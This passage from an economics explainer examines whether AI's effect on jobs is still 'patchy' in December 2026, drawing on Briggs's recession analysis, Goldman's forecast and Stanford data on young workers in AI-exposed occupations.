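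Briggs also looked at 25 occupations that past technologies had disrupted. For each percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in those occupations fell by an extra 4% over five years. If AI follows the same pattern, a recession that raised unemployment by 3 points would reduce employment in the most affected occupations by about an additional 12%.

One explanation is that companies put off unpleasant reorganisations until a downturn forces them to save money. The political writer Richard Hanania lists reasons a manager might keep staff whose work AI can already do, including loyalty, having someone to share the blame, and not wanting to feel guilty about firing people. Managers can more easily act on such reasons when business is good. Gimbel likewise expects a recession to be the next big test of AI's effect on jobs.

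The historical evidence covers only a few recessions, and the one in 2020 was unusual because of the pandemic. AI could also spread faster than earlier technologies and replace people even without a downturn. Still, if Briggs is right, low layoffs and steady productivity growth during an expansion are weak evidence of how many jobs companies could eliminate in the next recession. Goldman doesn't forecast a recession for 2027. It expects weak hiring and few layoffs to continue for another year before AI has a larger effect.

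### Does "patchy" still describe the evidence?

"Patchy" is still a fair description of AI's effect on jobs in December 2026, if it means uneven. Losses are concentrated among young workers and in a few occupations, and there is no sign of mass replacement in national data on layoffs or unemployment.

It is less fair if it means the evidence is too thin to take seriously. In January, Oxford Economics could attribute most of young graduates' difficulties to a weak economy and a growing supply of graduates. Those causes still matter, but neither readily explains why young workers have fallen further behind in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while older workers in exposed occupations have not.

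Whether the gap spreads to older workers is the next thing to watch, and the Stanford data contain a hint of this among 26-to-30-year-olds. At companies tracked since 2021, their employment in the most exposed occupations fell 7.4 points behind their employment in the least exposed (standard error 2.8). But the gap is smaller and less certain at companies tracked since 2018, and in the 2021 sample it almost disappears after adjusting for education.
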